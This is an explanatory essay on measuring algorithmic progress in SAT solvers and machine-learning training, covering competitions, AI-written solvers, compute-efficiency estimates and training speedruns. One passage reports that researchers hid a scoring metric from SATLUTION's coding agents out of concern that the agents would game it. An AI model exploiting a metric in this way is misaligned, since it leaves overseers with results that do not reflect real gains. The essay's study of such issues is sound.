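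MapleSat19 shows how much a solver's performance can depend on hardware. It solved about as many instances as Glucose on the new computer but a third fewer on the old one, so a comparison run only on modern machines would not reveal the difference.

Biere and colleagues called the original version of the experiment bogus because it had not checked the answers. One of the old solvers, zChaff, declared an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable within 0.1 seconds, and they counted further contradictory answers on both teams. They said that correcting the errors would make Team SW look much better than it did in the published result. The figures in the table come from a February 2021 update of the study, which checks whether each solver's answer is correct and still finds the two teams almost level.

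### Do the gains carry over to other uses?

Most people who use a SAT solver run it inside another program, which may produce formulas quite unlike those in the competition test set. If competition results measure general progress, newer winners should also be faster on those formulas.

Biere and colleagues mention several studies of this, including one in which Bruno Dutertre tested SAT solvers from 2019 on formulas from bit-vector problems. These are questions about the fixed-length binary numbers that computers calculate with, and they arise when engineers verify hardware or software. The newer solvers beat MiniSat, but they ranked differently than in the competition, and the solver that had come second there came seventh on these problems. Progress since MiniSat therefore carried over to these problems, but the competition ranking was a poor guide to which of the newest solvers a verification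 engineer should use.

Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva obtained a less favourable result in 2021. They compared the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. On all but two families of instances, they found no improvement over MiniSat, despite more than a decade of competitions since its release.

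A likely reason is that a MaxSAT program calls its SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas, and the solver keeps what it has learned between calls. Researchers call this incremental solving. In the competition's main track, by contrast, a solver gets one formula and up to 5,000 seconds. Simplifying the formula saves time over a long run but can waste it when each call takes a fraction of a second. Simplification can also cause problems when the next call adds clauses containing variables that the solver has already removed.

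This is not true of all incremental uses. Biere, Froleyks and Wenxi Wang used SAT solvers to find a formula's backbone, the variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. This also takes many related calls, but the modern solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin.

These studies come from researchers with opposing interests. Marques-Silva is one of the best-known proponents of the view that SAT solving has had no recent breakthrough, and Biere is the main developer of CaDiCaL. Their results are compatible because they concern different tasks. But each group reported on a use of SAT solvers that supported its own position, so the two findings together are a better guide than either alone. The speedup a user sees depends heavily on the application and can be close to zero even when the competition shows steady progress.

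### Solvers written by AI

Language models have made it much easier to tune a solver to a known set of instances, which makes the yearly change of instances more important. They also allow a clear test of whether the change works. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents SATLUTION, a system in which AI agents rewrite an entire solver. The team, mostly from the chip company NVIDIA, developed it on the 2024 competition problems and tested it on those of 2025.

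The agents started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one language model planned changes and another wrote the code. Programs checked that the new solver compiled and gave correct answers with valid proofs. If it passed, 800 processor nodes ran it on all 400 problems from 2024 in about an hour, and the agents used the results to plan the next cycle. The rules forbade code written for a single problem. After about 50 of the 70 cycles, the evolved solver began to beat the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 problems.

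The three best evolved solvers finished 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 instances, which the agents had not used. In the same test, the official winner finished 334 and the runner-up 331. So at least part of what the agents gained on the 2024 instances carried over to the 2025 instances, most of which no earlier competition had used.

The size of SATLUTION's advantage is less certain. The official winner solved 327 instances in the competition and the runner-up 321, so changing computers alone added 7 to 10 instances, not much less than SATLUTION's lead of 13. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because all the solvers ran on the same machines, but it shows how easily such counts change. If Yu and colleagues picked their three solvers from dozens of versions by looking at the 2025 results, luck also contributed. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because SATLUTION is closed-source.

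A lead of 13 instances may still represent a large gain in speed, because extra computing power adds few solved instances. In 2026, the winner of the main track solved 276 instances with one processor core and 5,000 seconds per instance. The winner of the parallel track solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per instance, which is 6.4 times as much processor time, according to SAtRes. Cores working in parallel lose some time to coordination, so the effective increase was less than 6.4 times.

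SATLUTION also shows how a scoring rule shapes a solver. When the agents' feedback was mainly the number of solved instances, they improved the solver most on unsatisfiable formulas. Yu and colleagues withheld the PAR-2 score for the first 33 cycles because they worried that the agents would find tricks to improve it. Once the agents saw the score, they focused on speeding up satisfiable formulas of medium and high difficulty, which lowers PAR-2 more.

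The official 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had similar results, and its developers also used language models to improve an existing solver. It solved 173 satisfiable instances, ten more than the runner-up, but 154 unsatisfiable ones, four fewer.

For 2026, the organizers created separate awards for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which are excluded from the regular prizes but must meet the same limits and proof requirements. Separate awards do not change what the test measures, since a solver tuned by hand and one tuned by an agent can be equally specialized.

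### One solver for each kind of problem

The most extreme specialization so far is in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026). The researchers had coding agents write a solver from scratch for each of 189 families, which are groups of formulas with the same origin. The families come from a public database of 31,809 formulas that the SAT community has collected over more than 20 years of competitions. For each family, the agent could study 80 per cent of the formulas, and the researchers held back the rest for the test. On average, a full run took an hour and a half and cost $37.

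They compared each specialist with whichever overall winner of the last four competitions did best on the family's training formulas. With a limit of 600 seconds, the specialist had a better PAR-2 score on 121 of the 189 families. The geometric mean improvement across all families was 12-fold, or 5-fold when proof-checking time was included. These are ratios of PAR-2 scores, not speedups.

Some specialized solvers win by detecting the puzzle that a formula encodes. In one family of formulas, the problem is whether a given number of rooks can be placed on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver works only with the clauses and can search for a very long time. The specialized solver detects the chessboard structure and proves that the placement is impossible because there are more rooks than rows.

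The held-out formulas allow a direct estimate of how much the specialists were tuned to the formulas the agents saw. For each solver, Green and colleagues divided its average score on the held-out formulas by its score on the training formulas, which is close to the tuning factor defined earlier. The median was 1.01 for the specialists and 1.00 for the general solvers, which had received no training in this experiment. Among the AI-written solvers, 6.0 per cent did more than ten times worse on the held-out formulas and 4.6 per cent did more than ten times better, which looks more like random variation than tuning.

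By that measure, the specialists are hardly tuned, yet most of them are useless outside their own family. When the researchers ran each one on the other families, only 27 attempted more than half of them. The rest mostly stopped at once and answered "unknown". A tuning factor depends on what counts as a fresh problem. The held-out formulas were new, but they came from the same sources as the training formulas, often from the same generating program run with different numbers.

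Even within a family, a small difference between the training and held-out formulas can make a specialist solver fail. The specialist for one graph-colouring family scored about 10,000 times worse than the general solver because of a single held-out formula, whose variables had been renamed and clauses reordered. The agent had seen no such formula in training. Without this formula, the specialist scored 14 times better than the general solver. Specialists for many other families handled reordered formulas, so the failure came from the gap in the training set, not from reordering itself.

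Green and colleagues also tested specialists inside five real programs. They took formulas from one job, had an agent write a specialist, and used it on a new job. The specialists beat the built-in solvers in two programs that check whether circuits are equivalent. They did not in two software verification tools and a package manager, partly because these tools do things the specialists could not, such as keeping what they have learned between related calls. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers test AI-improved solvers on varied workloads and measure how well the gains generalize.

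Green and colleagues report that a general solver built from more than 100 of their early specialists has already won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition, apparently the ranking for satisfiable formulas and, under the new rules, presumably among AI-generated solvers. One explanation is that many of the year's new instances belonged to families from earlier competitions, which the specialists already covered. Another is that the specialists contain techniques that help more widely, or that a good general solver handled the rest.

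If the first explanation is right, changing the instances every year is not enough, because the families stay the same. A stricter test would withhold whole families from developers, for example by scoring solvers separately on problems from sources that had never contributed before. That would be closer to what a user with a new application faces, but the ranking would use fewer instances, so luck would affect it more. Competition organizers are aware of this difficulty. The programme of an October 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl (2025), a German research centre for computer science, lists the question of how to avoid "(more or less) the same benchmarks every year" without making the results too random.

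## How are efficiency gains measured in machine learning?

AI forecasters used solver records before researchers had a comparable measure for neural networks. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. Grace wanted to judge how quickly algorithms might improve after human-level AI arrived. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware.

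The solver figures behind this conclusion varied a lot. Some MIP programs had roughly doubled in speed each year, close to the 90 per cent a year in Bixby's chained series, but Grace warned that people had singled out MIP after the fact because it had improved so much. Solvers in recent SAT competitions had gained only 5 to 15 per cent a year, while comparisons on problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress. For machine learning, Grace tracked accuracy, which had risen by smaller and smaller steps. A few points of accuracy cannot be compared directly with a tenfold speedup, so comparing the two fields required a different measure.

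### The computation needed for a fixed result

Machine-learning researchers now choose a fixed result, such as a score on a standard test, and compare how much computation it took to train an older and a newer model to reach it. The algorithmic efficiency gain is the older model's computation divided by the newer model's. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. If a network needed 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a certain accuracy in 2012 and a newer one needs 10¹⁷, the gain is a factor of 10.

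Counting operations instead of seconds keeps the speed of the computer out of the comparison, so nobody has to rerun old programs on new machines. But it also leaves out gains that a solver benchmark would count, such as those from FlashAttention, which performs the same operations faster by making better use of a chip's memory.

A single ratio can describe an efficiency gain only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. To allow for gains that vary with compute, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function *f*(*C*), such that training with the new method and *C* / *f*(*C*) operations gives the same performance as training with the old method and *C* operations.

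In an invented example, a model trained with the old method has error *C*^(−1/4), and one trained with the new method has error *C*^(−1/3).

| Computation, old method | Error reached | Computation, new method | Gain *f*(*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 10³ | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 10⁹ | 1,000 |

Here *f*(*C*) = *C*^(1/4), so the gain grows without limit as training runs get larger, even though neither method changes. If both errors fell with the same exponent, the gain would be the same in every row. The function is also undefined when the old method stops improving before it reaches the chosen result, because no amount of computation would be enough, much as an old solver may never finish a hard instance.

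### Estimates from published models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early estimate in 2020. They started from AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, and looked for later networks that matched its accuracy with less training computation. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would have become 11 times faster over the same period. AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019, so the estimate describes efficiency at a scale that leading developers had long since exceeded.

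For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted curves to the results of hundreds of models, relating how well each one predicted text to its training computation and its date. It estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. This estimate is very uncertain, since the interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold gain per year to a 1.5-fold one. Training computation grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the same period and contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

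Curves fitted to published models can misattribute gains between better methods and larger size, because the models with better methods also tended to be larger. A developer with a promising method has a reason to spend more on training it. Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 note on selection bias that correcting for such correlations could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten, leaving a gain of around 2,200-fold, or a doubling every year.

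*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces text prediction with a broader measure of ability. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, which assigns a capability to each model and a difficulty to each test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it.

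They then assumed that capability equals *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is the training computation, *k* is the benefit of additional computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Algorithmic efficiency therefore rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

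This figure depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only four models in each family. The first two LLaMA families imply annual gains of 5 and 4. LLaMA 3.1 has a lower *k*, which attributes more of the overall progress to algorithms and raises the gain to 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 family but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their estimates range from 1 to 50. They also assumed that *k* is constant, which rules out gains that depend on scale, and acknowledged that they had too little data to test this.

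### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

After a 22,000-fold gain, a modern language model with its old parts put back should need far more computation to reach the same result. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a Transformer, the type of network that almost all language models have used since its introduction in 2017. Their version was tiny by current standards, with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In experiments called ablations, they replaced one component at a time and measured how much computation the model then needed to predict text equally well.

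Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the simple formula a network applies between layers, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and moving a step that keeps numbers in a stable range reduced it by a factor of 1.87. The optimizer AdamW, which adjusts the parameters during training, needed 1.67 times less computation than an older method. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

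Gundlach and colleagues also replaced several components at once. Their oldest baseline was an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. They measured the combined gains in two ways, from curves fitted to models of many sizes and from individual training runs. The table compares these gains with the product of the separate ones.

| Changes | Product of separate gains | Combined, fitted curves | Combined, individual runs |
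|---|---|---|---|
| Newer components in a Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| All changes since the LSTM | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

Multiplying the gains from individual components overstated the total gain in every case, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.7. One reason could be that the components depend on each other. Suppose a model needs 25 units of computation with two components, 75 without either one of them, and 100 without both. Each component alone appears to reduce computation by a factor of 3, which multiplies to 9, but together they reduce it by a factor of only 4. Multiplication also inflated Bixby's chained series for solvers, though probably because the set of instances changed.

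The experiments left out some known improvements. Gundlach and colleagues take estimates for these from other studies, with a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text activates only part of the network, up to 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. The 22,000-fold estimate is still about 290 times larger.

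Data may account for a larger share of efficiency gains than other estimates suggest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. These gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold per year.

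Patel and Han could not compare models by how well they predicted text, because the text differed between collections. They instead used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, a noisier measure. They suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which can train on poor text without much harm. If so, the gain from data shrinks as models grow. They add that new recipes may have mattered mainly by making large training runs possible, since many older designs become unstable at that scale. A ratio measured on small models misses this effect.

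### Gains that grow with scale

To explain the rest of the 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and plotted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, against computation. They subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable loss, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The remaining loss fell as *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as *C*^(−0.093) for Transformers. Because the exponents differ, the gain increases with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. A Transformer with the older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one (−0.089), so the newer components appear to help about equally at every scale.

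The second change that depends on scale is a rule for dividing computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in computation into model size. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the efficiency gain from switching to the second rule. The gain is a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (their figure for a typical notable model of 2023) and more than 40 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The last figure has little practical meaning, since a developer using that much computation would probably have noticed the mistake. Even the 3.7 applies only if developers had been following the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models.

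Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, or 11.7 doublings. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 8.5 doublings, the new rule for allocating compute 1.9, and everything else 1.4. They attribute 88 per cent of the progress to the first two, whose benefit grows with scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain may be only about 20-fold. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would improve 32-fold in a decade, so a developer with a small computing budget may have gained less from algorithms than from better chips.

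These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors and covered budgets of around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 figure. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller than measured, and the curves still pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, which includes the 22,000 that the study set out to explain. The finding that the two changes account for most of the progress held throughout these variations.

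The exponents themselves are also open to doubt. Chinchilla's exponent for Transformers was 0.154 instead of 0.093, with different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. Researchers have spent years working out how to enlarge Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on enlarging LSTMs. They tuned only the learning rate for each type of network, and found that switching off a technique recommended for LSTMs in 2017 lowered a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes might improve the LSTM's curve and shrink the Transformer's measured gain, just as hand-tuning a 2001 solver would reduce the measured progress since then.

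The next table spreads each estimate evenly over its period.

| Estimate | Result held fixed | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | text prediction | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| The same, with Whitfill's correction | text prediction | 2012–2023 | about 2,200 | 2.0 |
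| Gundlach and colleagues | text prediction, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | ten tests, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | about 44 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | combined capability score | – | – | about 6 |

Gundlach and colleagues contrast their estimate of a 2.1-fold efficiency gain per year with 2.83-fold, the rate implied by a halving every eight months. But a 22,000-fold gain over the full eleven years averages only 2.5-fold per year, so the two studies' estimates are closer than the comparison suggests.

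The sixfold estimate differs from the others partly because it covers everything that raises test scores, including the later stages of training that follow pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using 10 times more pretraining computation. Those models also cost much more to run, which a measure of training computation leaves out.

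### The choice of reference model

When gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is the reference. In the invented example, a developer adopts the new method once and then increases the size of training runs from 10³ to 10⁶ operations. The gain over the old method rises from 10 to 100, even though the new method itself has not improved.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline, using a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on increasingly large budgets. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Extending the 63 per cent trend would therefore predict how much worse LSTMs would be at sizes at which nobody intends to build them.

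This matters most to forecasters who ask whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own algorithms without more hardware. If past gains needed growing budgets, they should expect slower progress once budgets stop growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small for the figures AI companies calculate internally.

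Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the efficiency gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that one, the gain is a factor of 2.5. He guesses that companies repeat such comparisons every few months, when their budgets have hardly changed, so the two answers would be close. This reasoning does not apply to public estimates that use a single reference for a decade.

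### A proven answer and a test score

When a solver finishes, it has returned a proven answer, so a user loses nothing by switching to a faster one. Two language models with the same score are not interchangeable in this way, because the score is only a proxy for the abilities people care about. Matching a score with a tenth of the computation is a tenfold gain only if the new model is also as good at those abilities.

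Figures from the leading AI companies show how much the choice of score matters. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models and proposed it as a shared measure of AI progress. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own curve and describes loss as an excellent research tool that leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

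According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. If loss is the fixed result, the three Claude models show practically no progress, even though their index scores clearly rose. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in loss, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable.

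Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that added computation contributed more than algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023. Both can be right, since the periods differ and Kaplan's statement covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Converting his statement into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much computation an earlier year's methods would have needed to match the 2026 models.

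Loss and capability can also diverge in the other direction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published losses, excluding an unreleased internal model. The logarithm of perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Measured capability did not accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers have not agreed on why.

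OpenAI calculated these losses on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden bend may come from how the company measured the losses. Even if the bend is real, the chart cannot show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs, because it plots loss against release date.

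## What happens when training methods are raced on fixed tasks?

Most estimates of training efficiency compare models that different developers built at different times, so methods, data and size change together. A race on a fixed task avoids much of this problem because, as in solver benchmarking, everyone has the same target and hardware, and the fastest entry wins. Of the two best-known races in machine learning, AlgoPerf covers many tasks and restricts tuning, while the NanoGPT speedrun has a single task and few restrictions.

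### AlgoPerf

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a project of the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The paper argued that progress on training algorithms had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare them. A training algorithm, or optimizer, has settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far it adjusts the parameters at each step. A learning rate that works well for one network can ruin the training of another.

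The first competition had eight tasks: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, translating text, predicting the properties of molecules, and two each in image classification and speech recognition. Each task fixes the data, the network, a target score and a time budget. Entrants may change the optimizer, the choice of training examples and the number of examples per step. The organizers time every entry on identical machines with eight graphics processors. An entry's overall score is the area under its Dolan–Moré performance profile, and an entry that was fastest on every task would score 1.

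Entrants compete under one of two tuning rules. Under external tuning, they submit a range for each setting and must use the same ranges for all tasks. The organizers draw five combinations from these ranges, run all five on a task and record the fastest time. They repeat this five times with new random seeds and take the median, so one lucky run doesn't decide the result. Under self-tuning, an entry must use the same settings on every task or find better ones during the timed run.

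### The first competition

Ten teams submitted 18 entries. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, with about 28 per cent faster training than the baseline. The published times show that this is a geometric mean reduction in training time, equivalent to a speedup of 1.39. The baseline was NAdamW, a version of the standard optimizer Adam, which scales each parameter's adjustment separately. Shampoo also takes account of how the parameters within a layer interact. Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, cutting training time by 8 per cent.

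The speedups behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Shampoo was more than twice as fast as the baseline on one image task but only about 5 per cent faster on one speech task, and it was the fastest entry on just two of the eight tasks. No entry reached the target on all eight. On one image task, only one entry reached it reliably, although Shampoo and the baseline each reached it in at least one of their five attempts. The average also treats a failed run as finishing at the end of the time budget. As a result, an entry called CASPR Adaptive had the third-best average speedup although only four of its eight task times counted.

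### Tasks that entrants had not seen

AlgoPerf also had a safeguard that most solver benchmarks lack. After entries were final, the organizers created six variants of the tasks, for example by changing a network's activation function or normalization layers. If an entry did badly on a variant, its time on the original task did not count.

Under external tuning, entries lost a time in this way in seven cases, but this is weak evidence of overfitting. In six of them, the entry reached the variant's target. It lost its time because the rules discarded any result more than four times slower than the fastest, and CASPR Adaptive was extremely fast on the molecule task. Leaving out the variants would have changed the order of only two entries.

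The published times allow a more direct test. On five tasks, the winners and their baselines finished both the original and the variant, so we can compare the winners' geometric mean speedups on the two versions.

| Winner compared with its baseline | Five known tasks | Their unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 1.13 | 1.05 |

Shampoo's advantage grew on the unseen variants, although we would expect it to shrink if its entrants had fitted it to the known tasks. Perhaps the baseline was fitted more closely to those tasks than Shampoo was. Schedule-Free's advantage shrank slightly, but five tasks are too few to rule out chance. The variants also closely resembled the originals, so they were a much easier test than a new application would be.

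Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended replacing the variants with one or two ordinary tasks in future rounds. Scoring the competition had taken about 49,000 hours on an eight-processor machine, and nobody can prepare the variants until all entries are final. They acknowledge that the variants may have discouraged overfitting, which can't be determined from the results. Extra public tasks make narrow tuning harder, but entrants can study them between rounds, as solver developers study MIPLIB.

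### The 2026 round

The next set of results came in autumn 2026, with 13 entries under the self-tuning rule. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes newer hardware and a ninth task, in which a small language model learns to predict web text. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, in an improved version that reached the target on six of the nine tasks. Its developers had changed how it handles batch normalization, a component of some networks, because an earlier version had failed on an image task. Although they made the change in response to a known task, it should help with any network that uses batch normalization.

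Second place went to an entry labelled AdEMAMix, a method that adds a slow-moving average of past adjustments to AdamW. The entry was set to phase in this average over 500,000 steps, but the training runs lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average hardly ever took effect and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. A version of AdEMAMix that did use the average came twelfth. To anyone who hadn't read the code, the ranking would have seemed to be evidence for the new method.

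The round also shows how much a method's score can depend on its settings. Muon, a newer optimizer, had two entries, written in different programming frameworks. Changing the framework raised its score by 0.012, dividing its calculations among the processors added 0.017, and switching to better settings added 0.109. The better version came sixth, but it would have come first if the targets had been 12 per cent easier.

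### When only the new method is tuned

Researchers usually have more reason to tune the optimizer they propose than the older one they compare it with. AlgoPerf's organizers blame weak baselines and undisclosed tuning for much of the confusion about which optimizers are best. The 2026 report has the figures needed to estimate how much difference unequal tuning can make.

Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of several optimizers on all nine tasks. The score for a task is its time budget divided by the time needed to reach the target, so a higher score means faster training. When each optimizer used its best single combination for all tasks, NAdamW averaged 0.989 and Muon 0.927. When each used its best combination for each task, NAdamW averaged 1.509 and Muon 1.973. Dividing either Muon score by either NAdamW score gives four different estimates of Muon's speedup.

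| | NAdamW with one setting for all tasks | NAdamW tuned for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Muon with one setting for all tasks | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Muon tuned for each task | 2.0 | 1.3 |

A paper that tuned Muon for each task but ran NAdamW on general settings would report that Muon was twice as fast. If both were tuned for each task, Muon's advantage would fall to 30 per cent, and if both ran on general settings, Muon would be slightly slower.

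This is the same distortion as in solver benchmarks. Tuning for each task made Muon 2.13 times faster (*k*(new)) and NAdamW 1.53 times faster (*k*(old)). If we take 0.94 as the general speedup, the formula for solvers gives 0.94 × 2.13 / 1 = 2.0 when only Muon is tuned and 0.94 × 2.13 / 1.53 = 1.3 when both are. Tuning both methods with the same effort therefore does not cancel the effect, because some methods benefit more from tuning than others. The relevant figure depends on how many runs the user can do. Someone who can do 100 trial runs would choose Muon, but someone who can train only once has no reason to prefer it.

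The exact values are uncertain. The best of 100 trials on each task depends partly on luck, as with solvers, and some of the times are extrapolated from runs that never reached the target. The optimizers also have different numbers of settings, so 100 trials cover some optimizers' settings more thoroughly than others'.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 processors to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The contest started from Andrej Karpathy's program for reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 124 million parameters. A copy of the project's notes from November 2024, on Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7* page, lists three rules. Entrants must not change how the training and test text is supplied,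 must use at most 124 million active parameters for each piece of text, and must reach the target loss. Anything else is "fair game", including changes to the network.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describe most of the later history.

| Date | Record | Main changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's program |
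| early October 2024 | 24.9 min | newer components, then Muon |
| November 2024 | 7.2 min | changes to the network, faster software |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | many smaller changes |
| autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | many smaller changes |
| February 2026 | 95 s | many smaller changes |
| October 2026 | 39.9 s | less precise arithmetic, a table of word sequences |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | a much larger table of word sequences |

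The total speedup is about 400-fold in 29 months, or 12-fold a year. But Karpathy's program mostly used 2019 methods, and many early records came from adding improvements that were already standard elsewhere. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the same speedup is about 2.4-fold a year. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, uses the longer period and finds a 1.6-fold annual gain in computation, based on records up to early 2026.

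Most new records are only slightly faster than the last. In Brunborg's list, about 70 per cent of the improvements since January 2025 cut the time by less than 2 per cent. Timing the same program under a new procedure once changed the record from 176 seconds to 179.8, a bigger difference than many of the improvements.

### Which speedrun gains are general?

Muon is the clearest example of a general gain. It rescales each matrix of adjustments so that all directions count about equally, whereas an ordinary optimizer can make large adjustments in a few directions and neglect the rest. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, developed many of Muon's details in an earlier contest on a small image-recognition task, so the method had already carried over from images to text when it entered the speedrun. The three records that introduced Muon, improved it and divided its calculations among processors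 together made training about 1.6 times as fast. According to *Aster* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, a very large Chinese language model, then trained the model with Muon.

Muon's advantage still depends on the task. Kasimbeg and colleagues summarize several comparisons by other researchers. Muon did best on short training runs of language models, but the optimizers SOAP and Kron overtook it on longer ones, so a speedrun that ends in a minute tests Muon where it is strongest. Muon also performed most consistently across 17 tabular datasets and beat AdamW at training diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

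Other gains apply only to the speedrun. One record came from limiting the number of documents processed together to match the typical document length in FineWeb. Others came from adjusting the learning-rate schedule to the exact length of the run. These changes are like solver rules that speed up a few library instances, except that the speedrun has only one instance.

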